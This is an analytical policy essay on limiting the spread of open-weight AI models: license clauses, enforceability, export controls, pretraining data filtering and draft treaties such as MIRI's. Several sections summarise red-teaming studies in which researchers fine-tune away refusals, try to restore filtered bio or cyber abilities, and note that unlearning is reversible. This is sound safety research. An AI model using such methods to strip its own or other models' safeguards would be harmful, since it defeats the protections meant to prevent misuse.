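Meta's FAQ shows how narrow this restriction is. A resident of Munich who works for a Texan company may use the model in that job but not for a private project. The Texan company may have developers in its Munich office work on the model and may sell the product throughout the EU. An American subsidiary of a German company may also use the model, provided the German company takes no part in development or distribution. A treaty clause copied from these terms would let an arms maker in a non-party state use a withheld model through a subsidiary in a party state.

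Meta also added a technical barrier. Durner, in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*, found a notice on the Hugging Face pages for the multimodal Llama 3.2 models that Meta had disallowed access in the EU. Because the barrier is based on location and the license clause on domicile, the barrier could block the Texan company's licensed staff in Munich and let through an unlicensed German on holiday in New York.

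### Tencent's territory

Tencent (2025) went much further in the license for HunyuanImage 3.0, an image model released in September 2025. The license applies only in the "Territory", which Tencent defines as the world except the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Nobody may use, copy, change or distribute the model outside the Territory. The ban also covers the model's output, so a designer who makes a picture in Tokyo apparently may not display it in Seoul, although Tencent elsewhere disclaims any rights in what users generate. Tencent had already used the same exclusion in January 2025 for a model that makes 3D objects.

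The Hunyuan license also bans military use and requires companies with more than 100 million monthly users to get permission. Its terms cover models distilled from Hunyuan. Anyone who passes the model on must include the use restrictions as an enforceable term in their own agreement and tell later users about them.

The license's wording would suit a treaty very well. If a list of non-party states replaced its three exclusions, the license would forbid using the model in those states or supplying it to them, and would also cover distilled copies.

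### Why the companies wrote these clauses

Meta announced in 2024 that it would not release a multimodal Llama in the EU "due to the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* reports that the company still planned to release it in the United Kingdom, despite similar data protection laws there.

Tencent's license gives no reason for its exclusions. They make little sense as foreign policy, since they cover South Korea but neither Japan nor the United States. They could easily be the places where Tencent's lawyers expected trouble from regulators. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business news site, reports that MiniMax, another Chinese company, excluded almost the same places from the license for its video model, H3: the EU, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the United States. MiniMax attributed the first three exclusions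 to changing regulation, and its head of developer relations attributed the American one to a copyright lawsuit by Hollywood studios. Organisations in the excluded places can still apply for permission if they promise compliance measures.

A territorial clause can be useful to a company even if the company never enforces it. A regulator or plaintiff may have to show that the company supplied its product in their country. If the company refused to license the product there, it can reply that it did not supply it and that local users acted without permission. The company can make this argument even if thousands of people in the country have the file, although the argument may fail.

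Many of the bans on particular uses also look like protection against liability. Meta's FAQ gives the example of an electric company that wants to use Llama to help manage Burlington's power grid, which the policy forbids. The company is not suspected of hostile intentions, but if the grid failed, Meta could point to the ban. The same policy forbids users to practise medicine or law without a license. The military ban may reflect ethical or reputational concerns too, but Meta later made exceptions to it, which shows that it was never a fixed principle.

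### Permissive licenses and the terms of 2026

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, and Huxiu reports that it used the same license for V4-Pro, including a new version of the weights released on 13 August 2026. Many Qwen models use the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 license. Neither license excludes a country or bans military use, so an army that runs one of these models has the developer's permission. The army could breach the MIT License only in a minor way, such as by leaving out the copyright notice when it passes on a copy.

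Tencent has since moved in DeepSeek's direction with its main language model. *Hy3 preview* still came under the company's own community license, but the finished Hy3, released on 6 July 2026, has an Apache 2.0 license (Tencent, 2026). On the model's Hugging Face page, a user in the EU thanked Tencent for removing the "EU license blocks". Tencent even named a South Korean company, Cafe24, among the partners that would offer Hy3 to customers. A company can drop a territorial clause as freely as it adopted one, as Tencent did when it wanted users around the world.

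Other Chinese companies added conditions in 2026, but for commercial reasons. Moonshot's license for Kimi K3 sets conditions for "model as a service" businesses, which sell others access to a model to run or fine-tune. Any such business that, with its affiliates, has more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* quotes the definition, which excludes products that merely have the model built into particular features. Huxiu points out that the threshold counts all of a company's revenue, whatever its source. A cloud company with $10 billion in revenue therefore needs an agreement from its first day of offering K3, even though a start-up that earns $19 million entirely from selling access to models does not.

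Alibaba set the threshold at $50 million for Qwen3.8-Max and extended it to makers of "AI work assistants", mainly programming and office tools that compete with Alibaba's own. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B stayed under Apache 2.0. For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, released on 26 August, Alibaba removed the threshold, so any company in either business must get permission before using it commercially.

| Model | License | Limits on place, use or size of business |
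|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Meta's own | No military use; no multimodal rights for users based in the EU; permission needed above 700 million monthly users |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | Tencent's own | No use in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea; no military use; permission needed above 100 million monthly users |
| Tencent Hy3 | Apache 2.0 | None |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | MIT | None |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Apache 2.0 | None |
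| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba's own | Separate agreement for model hosts and makers of AI work assistants with more than $50 million in revenue |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | Separate agreement for model hosts with more than $20 million in revenue |
| MiniMax H3 | MiniMax's own | No license in the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea without special permission |

Huxiu compares the new commercial terms to the license changes that MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp made from 2018 on, after cloud companies began selling their free software as a service. The terms govern who earns money from running a model and leave internal use free, so a ministry that runs K3 on its own servers apparently owes Moonshot nothing and breaks no rule.

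### Whether anyone owns copyright in weights

A developer that owned the copyright in its weights could enforce it against anyone who held a copy, including people who never agreed to the license. American copyright law protects original expression by a human author, but nobody chooses the individual weights, because an algorithm adjusts them to reduce the model's errors. In Feist v. Rural (1991), the Supreme Court refused copyright protection to the listings in a telephone directory, however much work had gone into collecting them. By the same reasoning, the cost of training does not make weights original.

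Developers can argue that copyright should protect model weights because choosing the data, designing the architecture and steering the training are creative enough. They can also compare weights to object code, which courts protect even though a machine produces it. This second argument is weaker, because object code translates a program that a person wrote and weights do not. American courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights. Copyright protects the accompanying software and documentation much more firmly, but a user can run the model with other software.

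The answer may differ in Hong Kong, whose law governs Tencent's license. Hong Kong follows British law in protecting some computer-generated works that have no human author. The owner is whoever made the arrangements for creating the work. Tencent might therefore have a better claim in Hong Kong than Meta has in California, if a judge accepted that a file of numbers is a kind of work the law covers.

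Both companies worked around the uncertainty by licensing their "intellectual property or other rights" in the model without naming those rights. Trade-secret law can protect the weights of a closed model, but that protection ends when the weights are published because they are no longer secret.

### Whether a downloader has agreed to anything

If copyright does not protect the weights, the developer has to rely on contract, which binds only people who agreed to it. In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a license against a buyer of telephone listings on disc, even though the listings probably had no copyright protection. The judges added that the license would not bind someone who found the disc in the street. A person who downloads weights from a mirror is in much the same position.

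Under Meta's agreement, users accept the terms by clicking "I Accept" or by using or distributing any part of the model. American courts readily enforce terms that users accept by clicking, but they hesitate to infer agreement from use when people may not have seen the terms. In Specht v. Netscape (2002), an appeals court refused to hold users to a license they would have found only by scrolling below the download button. A user is more likely to have known of the terms if the license file is in the same folder as the weights, but a torrent or a renamed copy may not include that file.

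An employee who clicks to accept a model's license may not bind their employer. Meta's agreement requires anyone who accepts for an organisation to have legal authority to do so. A junior engineer in a ministry rarely has authority to make contracts for the state, so the ministry could argue that it never agreed.

### Who can sue, and where

Only the developer, as the other party to the license, can normally sue for breach of contract. A government worried about a military use has no claim under the license, and neither does a victim of that use. The developer may not want to pay for a lawsuit that would recover nothing and draw attention to a misuse of its product. It can also forgive the breach or license the use afterwards.

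A developer has to learn of a breach before it can enforce its license. Meta states in its FAQ that it cannot see what users put into a downloaded model or what comes out. ChatBIT, which Meta called a breach of its terms, became known because its makers published a paper about it, and a military user that publishes nothing is unlikely to be sued.

Disputes under Meta's agreement go to the courts of California, and those under Tencent's go to the courts of Hong Kong. These courts suit the developers, but their judgments have little effect on a defendant with no assets there. The developer would have to ask a court in the defendant's country to enforce the judgment, and that court may refuse. American copyright law generally does not apply to copying that takes place entirely abroad, so Meta would usually have to bring a copyright claim under local law, where the status of weights might be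 just as uncertain.

### What a court could order

Both licenses let the developer end the agreement after a breach. The user must then delete the model and stop using it, but this is hard to verify. One forgotten backup is enough to restore the model, and anyone the user already gave a copy to still has it.

Money is also a poor remedy. Contract damages usually compensate the developer for what it lost, and a developer that gives its weights away loses no sale. Meta might claim the fee it would have charged for a special license, but it has no price list for military use. If American copyright applied and Meta had registered the work in time, a court could award up to $150,000 for wilful infringement without proof of loss, but that is small compared with a defense budget.

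Sending a copyright complaint to a repository, as Meta did after the LLaMA leak, is faster than suing. An American host has good reason to comply because it can otherwise lose its protection from liability for what users post. The complaint may work even if a court would later decide that copyright doesn't cover weights, but only against public copies.

### How terms get lost on the way

Most users of a popular model have a version that a third party adapted, compressed or built into a program, so the original license terms reach them only if each third party keeps those terms. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, audited 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face and 140,000 software projects on GitHub. In 35.5 per cent of the steps from a model to an application, the application's makers dropped restrictive clauses by releasing their work under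 permissive terms.

If three handovers in a row each lost the restrictions at that rate, only about 27 per cent of the resulting products would still carry them. This is an illustration, since Jewitt and colleagues measured one kind of handover and the rate could be quite different for others. They also measured license labels, not how often anyone used a model for a forbidden purpose, and much of the loss may be due to carelessness.

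A programmer who labels a Llama derivative as MIT-licensed cannot give away Meta's rights, so any copyright Meta has would survive the mistake. But the next user sees only the permissive label, so Meta would struggle to show that this person knew of its terms, let alone agreed to them.

Large developers also depart from license terms. Meta's FAQ says that anyone who uses Llama 3.3 to make another model and distributes it must begin the new model's name with "Llama". DeepSeek named one such model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The word order is trivial, but conditions that anyone can check at a glance are the easiest to enforce, and a ban on military use is much harder to police.

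Software could correct some of the license labels. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that encodes almost 200 license clauses, and they report that it can resolve 86.4 per cent of the license conflicts in applications. A repository could run such a tool on every upload and reject any that had lost their license terms, but this would not check private copies.

### A defense ministry and a mirror

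Suppose a state outside the coalition wants a model to summarize intercepted messages. An engineer in its defense ministry downloads Llama 4 from a mirror in a third country without clicking to accept the license, copies the file to an isolated network and fine-tunes it there. This breaks Meta's policy on military use and espionage, if the policy applies to the ministry at all.

Meta would have to learn of the project from a leak or a public statement. It could then sue in California, where the ministry would claim state immunity. American law denies immunity for some commercial activities, and Meta might argue that taking a software license is one of them. It would also need to show a sufficient connection between the ministry's conduct and the United States, which is difficult when the download and the use both happened abroad. Even if Meta won, it could not collect by seizing military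 property, which American law specifically protects from creditors of foreign states.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Meta has a 10 per cent chance of finding out about the breach, a 20 per cent chance of suing if it does, a 25 per cent chance of winning if it sues, and a 10 per cent chance of collecting if it wins. The chance that the ministry pays is then 1 in 2,000. If the judgment would be $10 million, the ministry's expected loss is $5,000.

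A large cloud company headquartered in the coalition would be more likely than the ministry to pay damages if it sold a model in breach of the license. Its offer is public, so the chance of discovery might be 80 per cent. If the developer sues half the time, wins half of those cases and always collects, the company has a 20 per cent chance of paying. The same $10 million judgment then has an expected cost of $2 million, besides the cost of the lawsuit and the damage to its business. The clause would therefore restrain the cloud company but not the ministry.

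### What an export license does differently

Export control applies before delivery and binds the supplier, whom the government can usually hold to account. A license clause lets the supplier deliver first and relies on the recipient to keep a promise that may be impossible to enforce.

An exporter who applies for a license has to name the buyer and the intended use, and officials can check both. The exporter also screens customers against government lists, because a mistake may lead to penalties. Someone who downloads an open-weight model ticks a box or fills in a form at most, and doesn't have to do either on a mirror site.

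A breach of contract is a private matter, but wilfully violating American export law is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Companies also face large civil penalties, such as the $300 million Seagate agreed to pay in 2023 for selling hard drives to Huawei without the required Commerce Department licenses. No developer could expect to recover that much from a user who broke the terms of a free model.

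American export rules can also follow a controlled product abroad, so a buyer in one country may need permission to resell it to another. Tencent's license imitates this by contract, requiring recipients to pass on its restrictions. This works only if every holder agrees to the terms and includes them in the next agreement. Export rules continue to apply even if someone leaves the terms out, at least to anyone who fears American penalties.

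Export controls work largely through fear. A bank, shipping company or chip distributor may refuse a doubtful order because it could lose its own access to American goods. Anthropic switched off two models within hours of the Commerce Department's letter in June 2026. No license clause has had a comparable effect on a user. An export control has no more direct power over a foreign defense ministry than a license clause does, but it can frighten the companies that the ministry would buy from. When a model is a free file on a mirror site, the ministry doesn't need to buy from a company, so neither instrument can stop it from getting the model.

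### Firms with something to lose inside the coalition

License terms influence companies that have lawyers and that have assets and reputations to protect. The best recent evidence is how companies have responded to Moonshot's new license. According to Huxiu, the chief executive of the American cloud company DigitalOcean confirmed a commercial agreement with Moonshot, although DigitalOcean could have downloaded the weights without one. He said the agreement included help with deployment and early access to the next model. Reuters reported that Moonshot was also in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google in late August, and sought up to 30 per cent of their revenue from K3.

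Technical support and early access matter as much as the threat of legal action. Unlike a file already delivered, they have to be renewed, so a developer can refuse them to a company that breaks its terms. A coalition could similarly make its developers' technical support, updates and early access available only to hosts that refuse to serve non-parties.

Contracts also give governments something to regulate. *Kimi's Tightrope* (Webster and Xu, 2026) cites an argument by Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, that courts might not let the American government prohibit a plain download of foreign weights, because it could count as an exempt transfer of information. They argue that if an American host needs an agreement with Moonshot, there is clearly a transaction. The Commerce Department could then block it using its power over technology transactions with "foreign adversary"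 entities, or the government could prohibit it by putting Moonshot on a sanctions list.

They call the $20 million threshold "comically low" and expect almost all cloud platforms that resell models to exceed it. But Huxiu reports that SiliconFlow, which it describes as China's largest independent seller of model access, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025. Small hosts could therefore escape the requirement, and a non-party could hire one or set up its own. Still, a small host may not have enough chips to serve a model of K3's size to a whole government.

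An agreement of this kind would be most useful to a coalition against states that have to rent servers, often from a company that also does business in the coalition. If the developer's contract barred that company from running the model for non-parties, such a state would still have the weights but would have fewer places to run them.

### Whether a treaty could require standard terms

Parties could agree to require every developer in their territory to attach the same license to models above some threshold. The license would forbid use by non-party governments, require each user to pass the terms on, and require large hosts to sign an agreement. This requirement would rule out the MIT and Apache licenses for the covered models. It would not affect versions that developers had already published under those licenses, since the people who hold them already have permission to use and share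 them.

A treaty could also fix some weaknesses of private licenses. Parties could let governments sue for breaches, so that enforcement did not depend on the developer's willingness to sue. They could set fixed penalties in place of damages and promise to enforce one another's judgments. They could create a legal right in weights that bound even people who had never agreed to a license. Congress set a precedent in 1984 when it created a separate right for the layouts of computer chips, which did not fit well into copyright law, and other countries followed.

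Within the coalition, such a system could work reasonably well against companies. A repository would have to keep the terms attached and respond to complaints, and hosts would risk penalties for serving prohibited customers. Non-party states would have no duty to recognise the new right or judgments based on it. Their ministries could still download the weights from mirrors, so the treaty would not deny the weights to the states it was meant to exclude.

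Competition would also push developers to loosen their terms. When MiniMax published M2.7 in April 2026, it banned all commercial use without written permission. Two months later, for M3, it let businesses with less than $20 million in revenue from the product use the model after a simple notice. Some users thanked MiniMax for listening, though others still found its definition of commercial use vague. Huxiu observes that complicated terms are a burden on developers who can find an MIT-licensed model of similar quality. Standard terms across the coalition would stop its members from competing by loosening their licenses, but a developer outside the coalition could still do so.

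Strict terms would also conflict with open posting. A ban on supplying non-parties restricts how people pass the weights on, so weights under the standard license might not qualify for the exclusion for published material in American export rules. If weights in the covered class were subject to export control, a developer that posted them on an open website could be exporting them without an export license. To comply, it would have to check who was downloading them, as Meta tried to do with its first LLaMA model, and the release would no longer be open. This argument is weaker for Llama's present license, which lets people pass on the model as long as the terms go with it.

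## Releasing weights with dangerous abilities reduced

A license forbids some uses of a model but does not remove the abilities behind them. A developer could instead publish a model that lacks the dangerous abilities. A coalition would then not have to choose between releasing weights openly and denying them to non-party states. Its firms could post weights for models that translate, summarize and write ordinary software, but offer little help with a pathogen or a computer attack. This would work only if a state with its own engineers could not restore the missing abilities after downloading the weights.

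### Refusal training, removal and filtering

Refusal training leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights, and users can undo the training by fine-tuning. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of open-weight models from which users have deliberately removed the safeguards.

Developers can also try to remove the knowledge itself after training, which is called unlearning. Tse and colleagues report that unlearning has tended to hide hazardous knowledge rather than erase it, and that a little further training can bring it back.

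Filtering happens earlier, when the developer removes documents on a dangerous subject from the training data so the model never learns from them. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defenses, because nobody can reactivate an ability the model never acquired. Some developers of biological models already do this. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026).

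### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. Before the release, its researchers tested how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed the attacker could not build such a model from scratch but had expertise, suitable data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars.

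Further training reduced the model's refusals of unsafe requests to almost zero without harming its general abilities. The researchers then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cyberattacks. They compared the results with o3's, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

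The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of four biology tests and lower on the other three. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four more tests, run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than an updated DeepSeek-R1 that could search the web.

Training the model for computer attacks made little difference. On simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the altered model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75 per cent of a set of professional-level hacking exercises. It failed mostly because it managed time badly, misused tools and gave up too soon on promising approaches, problems that have little to do with hacking.

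OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded the model had not reached the High level in either field. OpenAI's test was much better than counting how often the published version refuses, because it measured what someone else could turn the model into. Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI judged the release by its own framework, without external oversight. SecureBio's part in the testing only partly answers this objection, since OpenAI still set the threshold and made the decision.

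For a treaty, the larger problem is that OpenAI's biology threshold is about help for novices. A state has trained biologists, and it may also have more money and data than the attacker in OpenAI's scenario. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that training the model on the documents OpenAI had filtered out might have further improved its ability in biology.

In the same tests, gpt-oss did about as well on biology questions as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, even though OpenAI had filtered out roughly half of several biology datasets before training gpt-oss and had not done so for o4-mini. Halving a dataset may achieve little because a model can learn the same fact from the documents that remain.

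### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested much more thorough filtering. The researchers, most of them from the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed mainly in which documents the researchers had removed from the training data.

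The filter first searched every document for terms connected with biological threats, such as "pathogen". The strictest version removed every document containing at least two of these terms, which came to 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents from the final stage and restored the harmless ones, so only 4.96 per cent were removed there. The checking took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

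The researchers measured knowledge with a public set of questions on subjects such as virology and the history of bioweapons. The questions are harmless, but someone who can answer them probably also knows related information that is harmful. When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

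O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, in up to 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. The models still resisted learning the subject. They report that this was more than ten times as much further training as earlier safeguards had withstood. They also took an unfiltered model and applied one of the best methods for removing knowledge after training. The method quickly stopped working, even when they trained the model further on harmless encyclopedia text.

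These are strong results against an amateur. But 300 million tokens is less than 0.1 per cent of the models' original training data, and the further training took about 17 hours on two AI chips. A state could easily train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle would be finding good text to train on. They note that the harmless question set and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make. Dangerous material would be harder to assemble, but a state with a weapons programme may already have it.

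Filtering also failed when the researchers supplied the missing information. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers and let the models read the relevant summary before answering. The filtered models did well because they could still read and reason about facts they lacked. Also applying the removal method after training made the models worse at using the summaries, but no combination of defenses withstood both further training and supplied information.

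O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model may add little. This is reassuring for single facts, but less so for a much stronger model that could combine a hundred papers into a plan. A multiple-choice test on a 6.9-billion-parameter model cannot measure that ability. The unfiltered model answered only about half of the original four-option questions correctly.

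### Later evidence on larger models

A frontier model has hundreds of times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and a larger model might learn a filtered subject from fragments the filter missed. The most encouraging evidence on this comes from Rathi and Radford, who studied a finer kind of filtering in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). They found that filtering reduced ability in the targeted subject more in larger models than in smaller ones, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*.

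But their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, so the finding is weak evidence about models a thousand times that size. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper and colleagues still consider it unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need more extensive filtering. They also ask whether dangerous abilities could emerge from documents that each look harmless. Nobody has publicly repeated the *Deep Ignorance* experiment on a frontier model, which would mean paying for a second full training run for comparison.

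### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Hy4

Two large Chinese developers applied the idea to cyberattack abilities in autumn 2026. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and planned to publish its weights by 4 November. The company said it had removed cyber-related material from the model's training data and exercises while keeping its general programming skills, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

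On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent, and a similar version without the reductions scored 90.5 per cent. The filtering therefore had some effect, but K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor, so anyone who switched to it from an earlier Kimi model would have gained hacking ability.

The remaining difference may also be easy to overcome. If a score of 81 per cent meant an 81 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt, at least one of two attempts would succeed about 96 per cent of the time, more often than a single attempt by the unreduced version. Moonshot's two percentages do not show whether repeated attempts are independent.

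Moonshot also seems to have filtered later in training than O'Brien and colleagues did. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, it removed the material from mid-training, which follows the first and largest stage, and from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. If the first stage still included text about hacking, K3.1 Pro may have more hacking knowledge than its score suggests, and further training could bring it out. The durability that O'Brien and colleagues measured would then not apply to K3.1 Pro.

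Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November, at first only through its own services, and promised to publish the weights and a safety report later. It limited the model's security training to defensive work, such as finding and fixing software flaws. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company left out material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and testing them for weaknesses. Tencent's own specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed a higher risk of helping users break into software.

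Tencent also said that Hy4 could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier, but the exclusions it described all concern hacking. UA.News' *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with safeguards against cyber misuse* reports that Tencent said Hy4 knows a good deal of biology but is weaker than some of the most advanced models at designing open-ended experiments. If the company is relying on that weakness, the protection may disappear as its models improve.

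All of these results come from the developers. The Indian Express wrote that nobody had independently verified Moonshot's figures, and the outside specialists at UK AISI / CAISI had assessed only the original K3, in July. Neither company has reported a test like OpenAI's, in which OpenAI staff tried to restore the missing ability. Without such a test, the scores apply only to the models as their developers made them, and a non-party state could modify those models.

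Ding and Anderson link these releases to China's proposed ban on exporting AI tools for attacks, which may have given both companies a reason to advertise restraint. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing attack-related material from training balanced cost and effectiveness well but was "not perfect".

### Why hacking is harder to remove than biology

Knowledge of how a particular virus spreads comes from a fairly small number of specialised documents. A developer can remove these from the training data and still have a model that writes good software and explains school biology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on such precise knowledge, but not on general tendencies such as producing abusive text, which a model can learn from almost anywhere in the data.

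Hacking depends much more on skills that a useful model needs anyway. Programmers repairing a flaw and attackers exploiting it both have to understand how the program can go wrong. Hy4's defensive training therefore covers part of what an attacker needs. Casper and colleagues call it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to beneficial ones.

OpenAI's tests support this view. If gpt-oss failed at hacking mostly because it planned badly and misused its tools, a later model that plans well and uses tools reliably will probably hack better even if its developer adds no hacking material. This could also explain why K3.1 Pro outperformed its predecessor despite the filtering.

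General research ability is even harder to separate from a model's other abilities. A treaty might aim to deny non-parties models that can speed up scientific or AI research, but this ability consists largely of programming, mathematics and reasoning, and a model without those would hardly be worth releasing.

### What a coalition could withhold this way

Releasing models with narrow biological knowledge filtered out could still help a coalition, mainly by keeping that knowledge from individuals and small groups. A developer could publish the filtered model and offer the missing knowledge only through a hosted service. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting a filtered closed model to a database of sensitive information when a trusted user needs it. A coalition could reserve such a service for its members, so a laboratory in a non-party state would get a useful general model but not the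 specialised help. States with strong biology programmes would lose little, because they could supply the missing material themselves.

The coalition would also have to agree on how much ability to remove. Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Under that standard, a developer can release weights that match the cyber ability of the most capable existing model, so the permitted level rises each time the frontier does. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level this way even if no single release made a clear difference, and they recommend considering absolute risk as well.

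A single unfiltered model of similar strength would undo the effort to keep dangerous abilities out of open-weight releases. Özcan and colleagues note that within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations.

With GLM-5.3 in August 2026, Z.AI kept the model's abilities but delayed releasing the weights. According to the framework Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI, vetted security partners tested the model first, other users then got hosted access, and the weights came last. Ding and Anderson report that Z.AI also warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published. This gave defenders time to make repairs, which filtering does not do, but anyone who waited for the weights got the full model.

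## Draft AI treaties and limits on release inside the coalition

Z.AI voluntarily let defenders test GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. A treaty could require every developer in the coalition to delay releases in this way, or forbid some releases altogether. One of the most detailed drafts so far does neither. It controls chips and training but contains little about publishing weights.

### The MIRI draft

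*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. MIRI expects catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every mental task. The draft's 15 articles describe a coalition that the United States and China would lead and other states would join. The coalition would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people went on using existing AI.

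The draft limits training by the number of operations. Developers need no approval below 10^22. Between 10^22 and 10^24, they must report their code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing at the site. The draft bans training above 10^24, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. It also bans further training of more than 10^23 operations on any model that existed before the agreement. By Scher and colleagues' figures, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and the larger gpt-oss model about 5 × 10^24, so coalition developers could not train either model again.

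Parties would also have to move every large group of AI chips into declared sites that inspectors monitor. The cut-off is the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running efficiently, they would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring is too slow for a banned training run.

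Non-parties would face a presumption of denial when buying AI chips or the machines that make them. Parties would also need the coalition's authorization to sell them other processors made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which include most phone and laptop chips. MIRI's *Summary* explains the focus on hardware by arguing that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, while the AI chip supply chain has a few bottlenecks. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

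### What the draft leaves open about weights

None of the draft's 15 articles forbids developers from publishing weights or supplying them to a non-party. Scher and colleagues mention bans on renting chips to non-parties or letting them use hosted models, but only as measures the coalition could add later. Under the current draft, a ministry in a non-party state could use the coalition's closed models and download its open ones.

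Article VIII, the closest the treaty comes to limiting publication, forbids parties from sharing prohibited research, including by publishing or teaching it. This research includes methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. A developer might therefore have to withhold a paper about its training method but still be free to post the weights. The article is unclear on whether weights made with a banned method reveal prohibited research, though officials could argue that they do.

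The training limits partly restrict releases too, since developers can't publish models they aren't allowed to train. Either country's inspectors could also refuse to approve a run because the developer planned to publish the result. But models below the limit will improve if methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after about 15 months, training a model as good as R1 would take fewer than 10^24 operations, and a developer could then train it with the inspectors' approval and post it online. Scher and colleagues propose the research ban largely to stop this kind of progress.

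The draft would not prevent the use of models that are already public. It counts 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025, many of them with open weights, and concludes that a treaty can stop only large modifications. Most of the changes that worry safety researchers are small. O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million tokens when they tried to teach their filtered models about biological threats. Training R1 on that much text, with 37 billion parameters in use for each token, would take about 6.7 × 10^19 operations, less than 1 per cent of the level at which monitoring begins. The draft could keep a state from making a published model much more capable in general, but not from removing its refusals or training it for a narrow purpose.

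This approach is reasonable only if the models already in circulation are safe to run. Scher and colleagues published the draft in November 2025, eight months before Kimi K3. They accept that once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by being run, governments would have to control its use as well as training. If a developer released the weights of such a model before the treaty took effect, inspectors would have to watch every computer able to run it, including those below the 16-chip limit.

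The path to the agreement that Scher and colleagues sketch leaves time for that to happen, because none of the steps before the full agreement limits publication. The path starts with joint declarations, secure communication channels and notice of large training runs. The United States and China could later add a release limit without asking any other party, since amendments need only the consensus of an executive council whose first members are those two countries.

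### The Secure Chips Agreement and proposals that name weights

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also relies on restricting chips. He proposes an international agency to set AI safety standards, and a Secure Chips Agreement under which members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that met those standards. A state that later complied could buy chips again. The restriction is much narrower than MIRI's, covering less than 1 per cent of high-end chips.

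Belfield wants the agreement to stop risky models from spreading. He argues that frontier training will soon cost too much for any university, start-up or open-source group. That may be true, but one rich company that publishes its model spares everyone else the expense. He also argues that states cannot usefully stockpile chips, because new generations quickly make old ones uncompetitive. Having older chips matters for frontier training, but much less for running a published model.

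The two proposals also differ on China. Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, although a release limit would need to cover Chinese developers. MIRI's draft makes China a founding member, which is much harder to negotiate.

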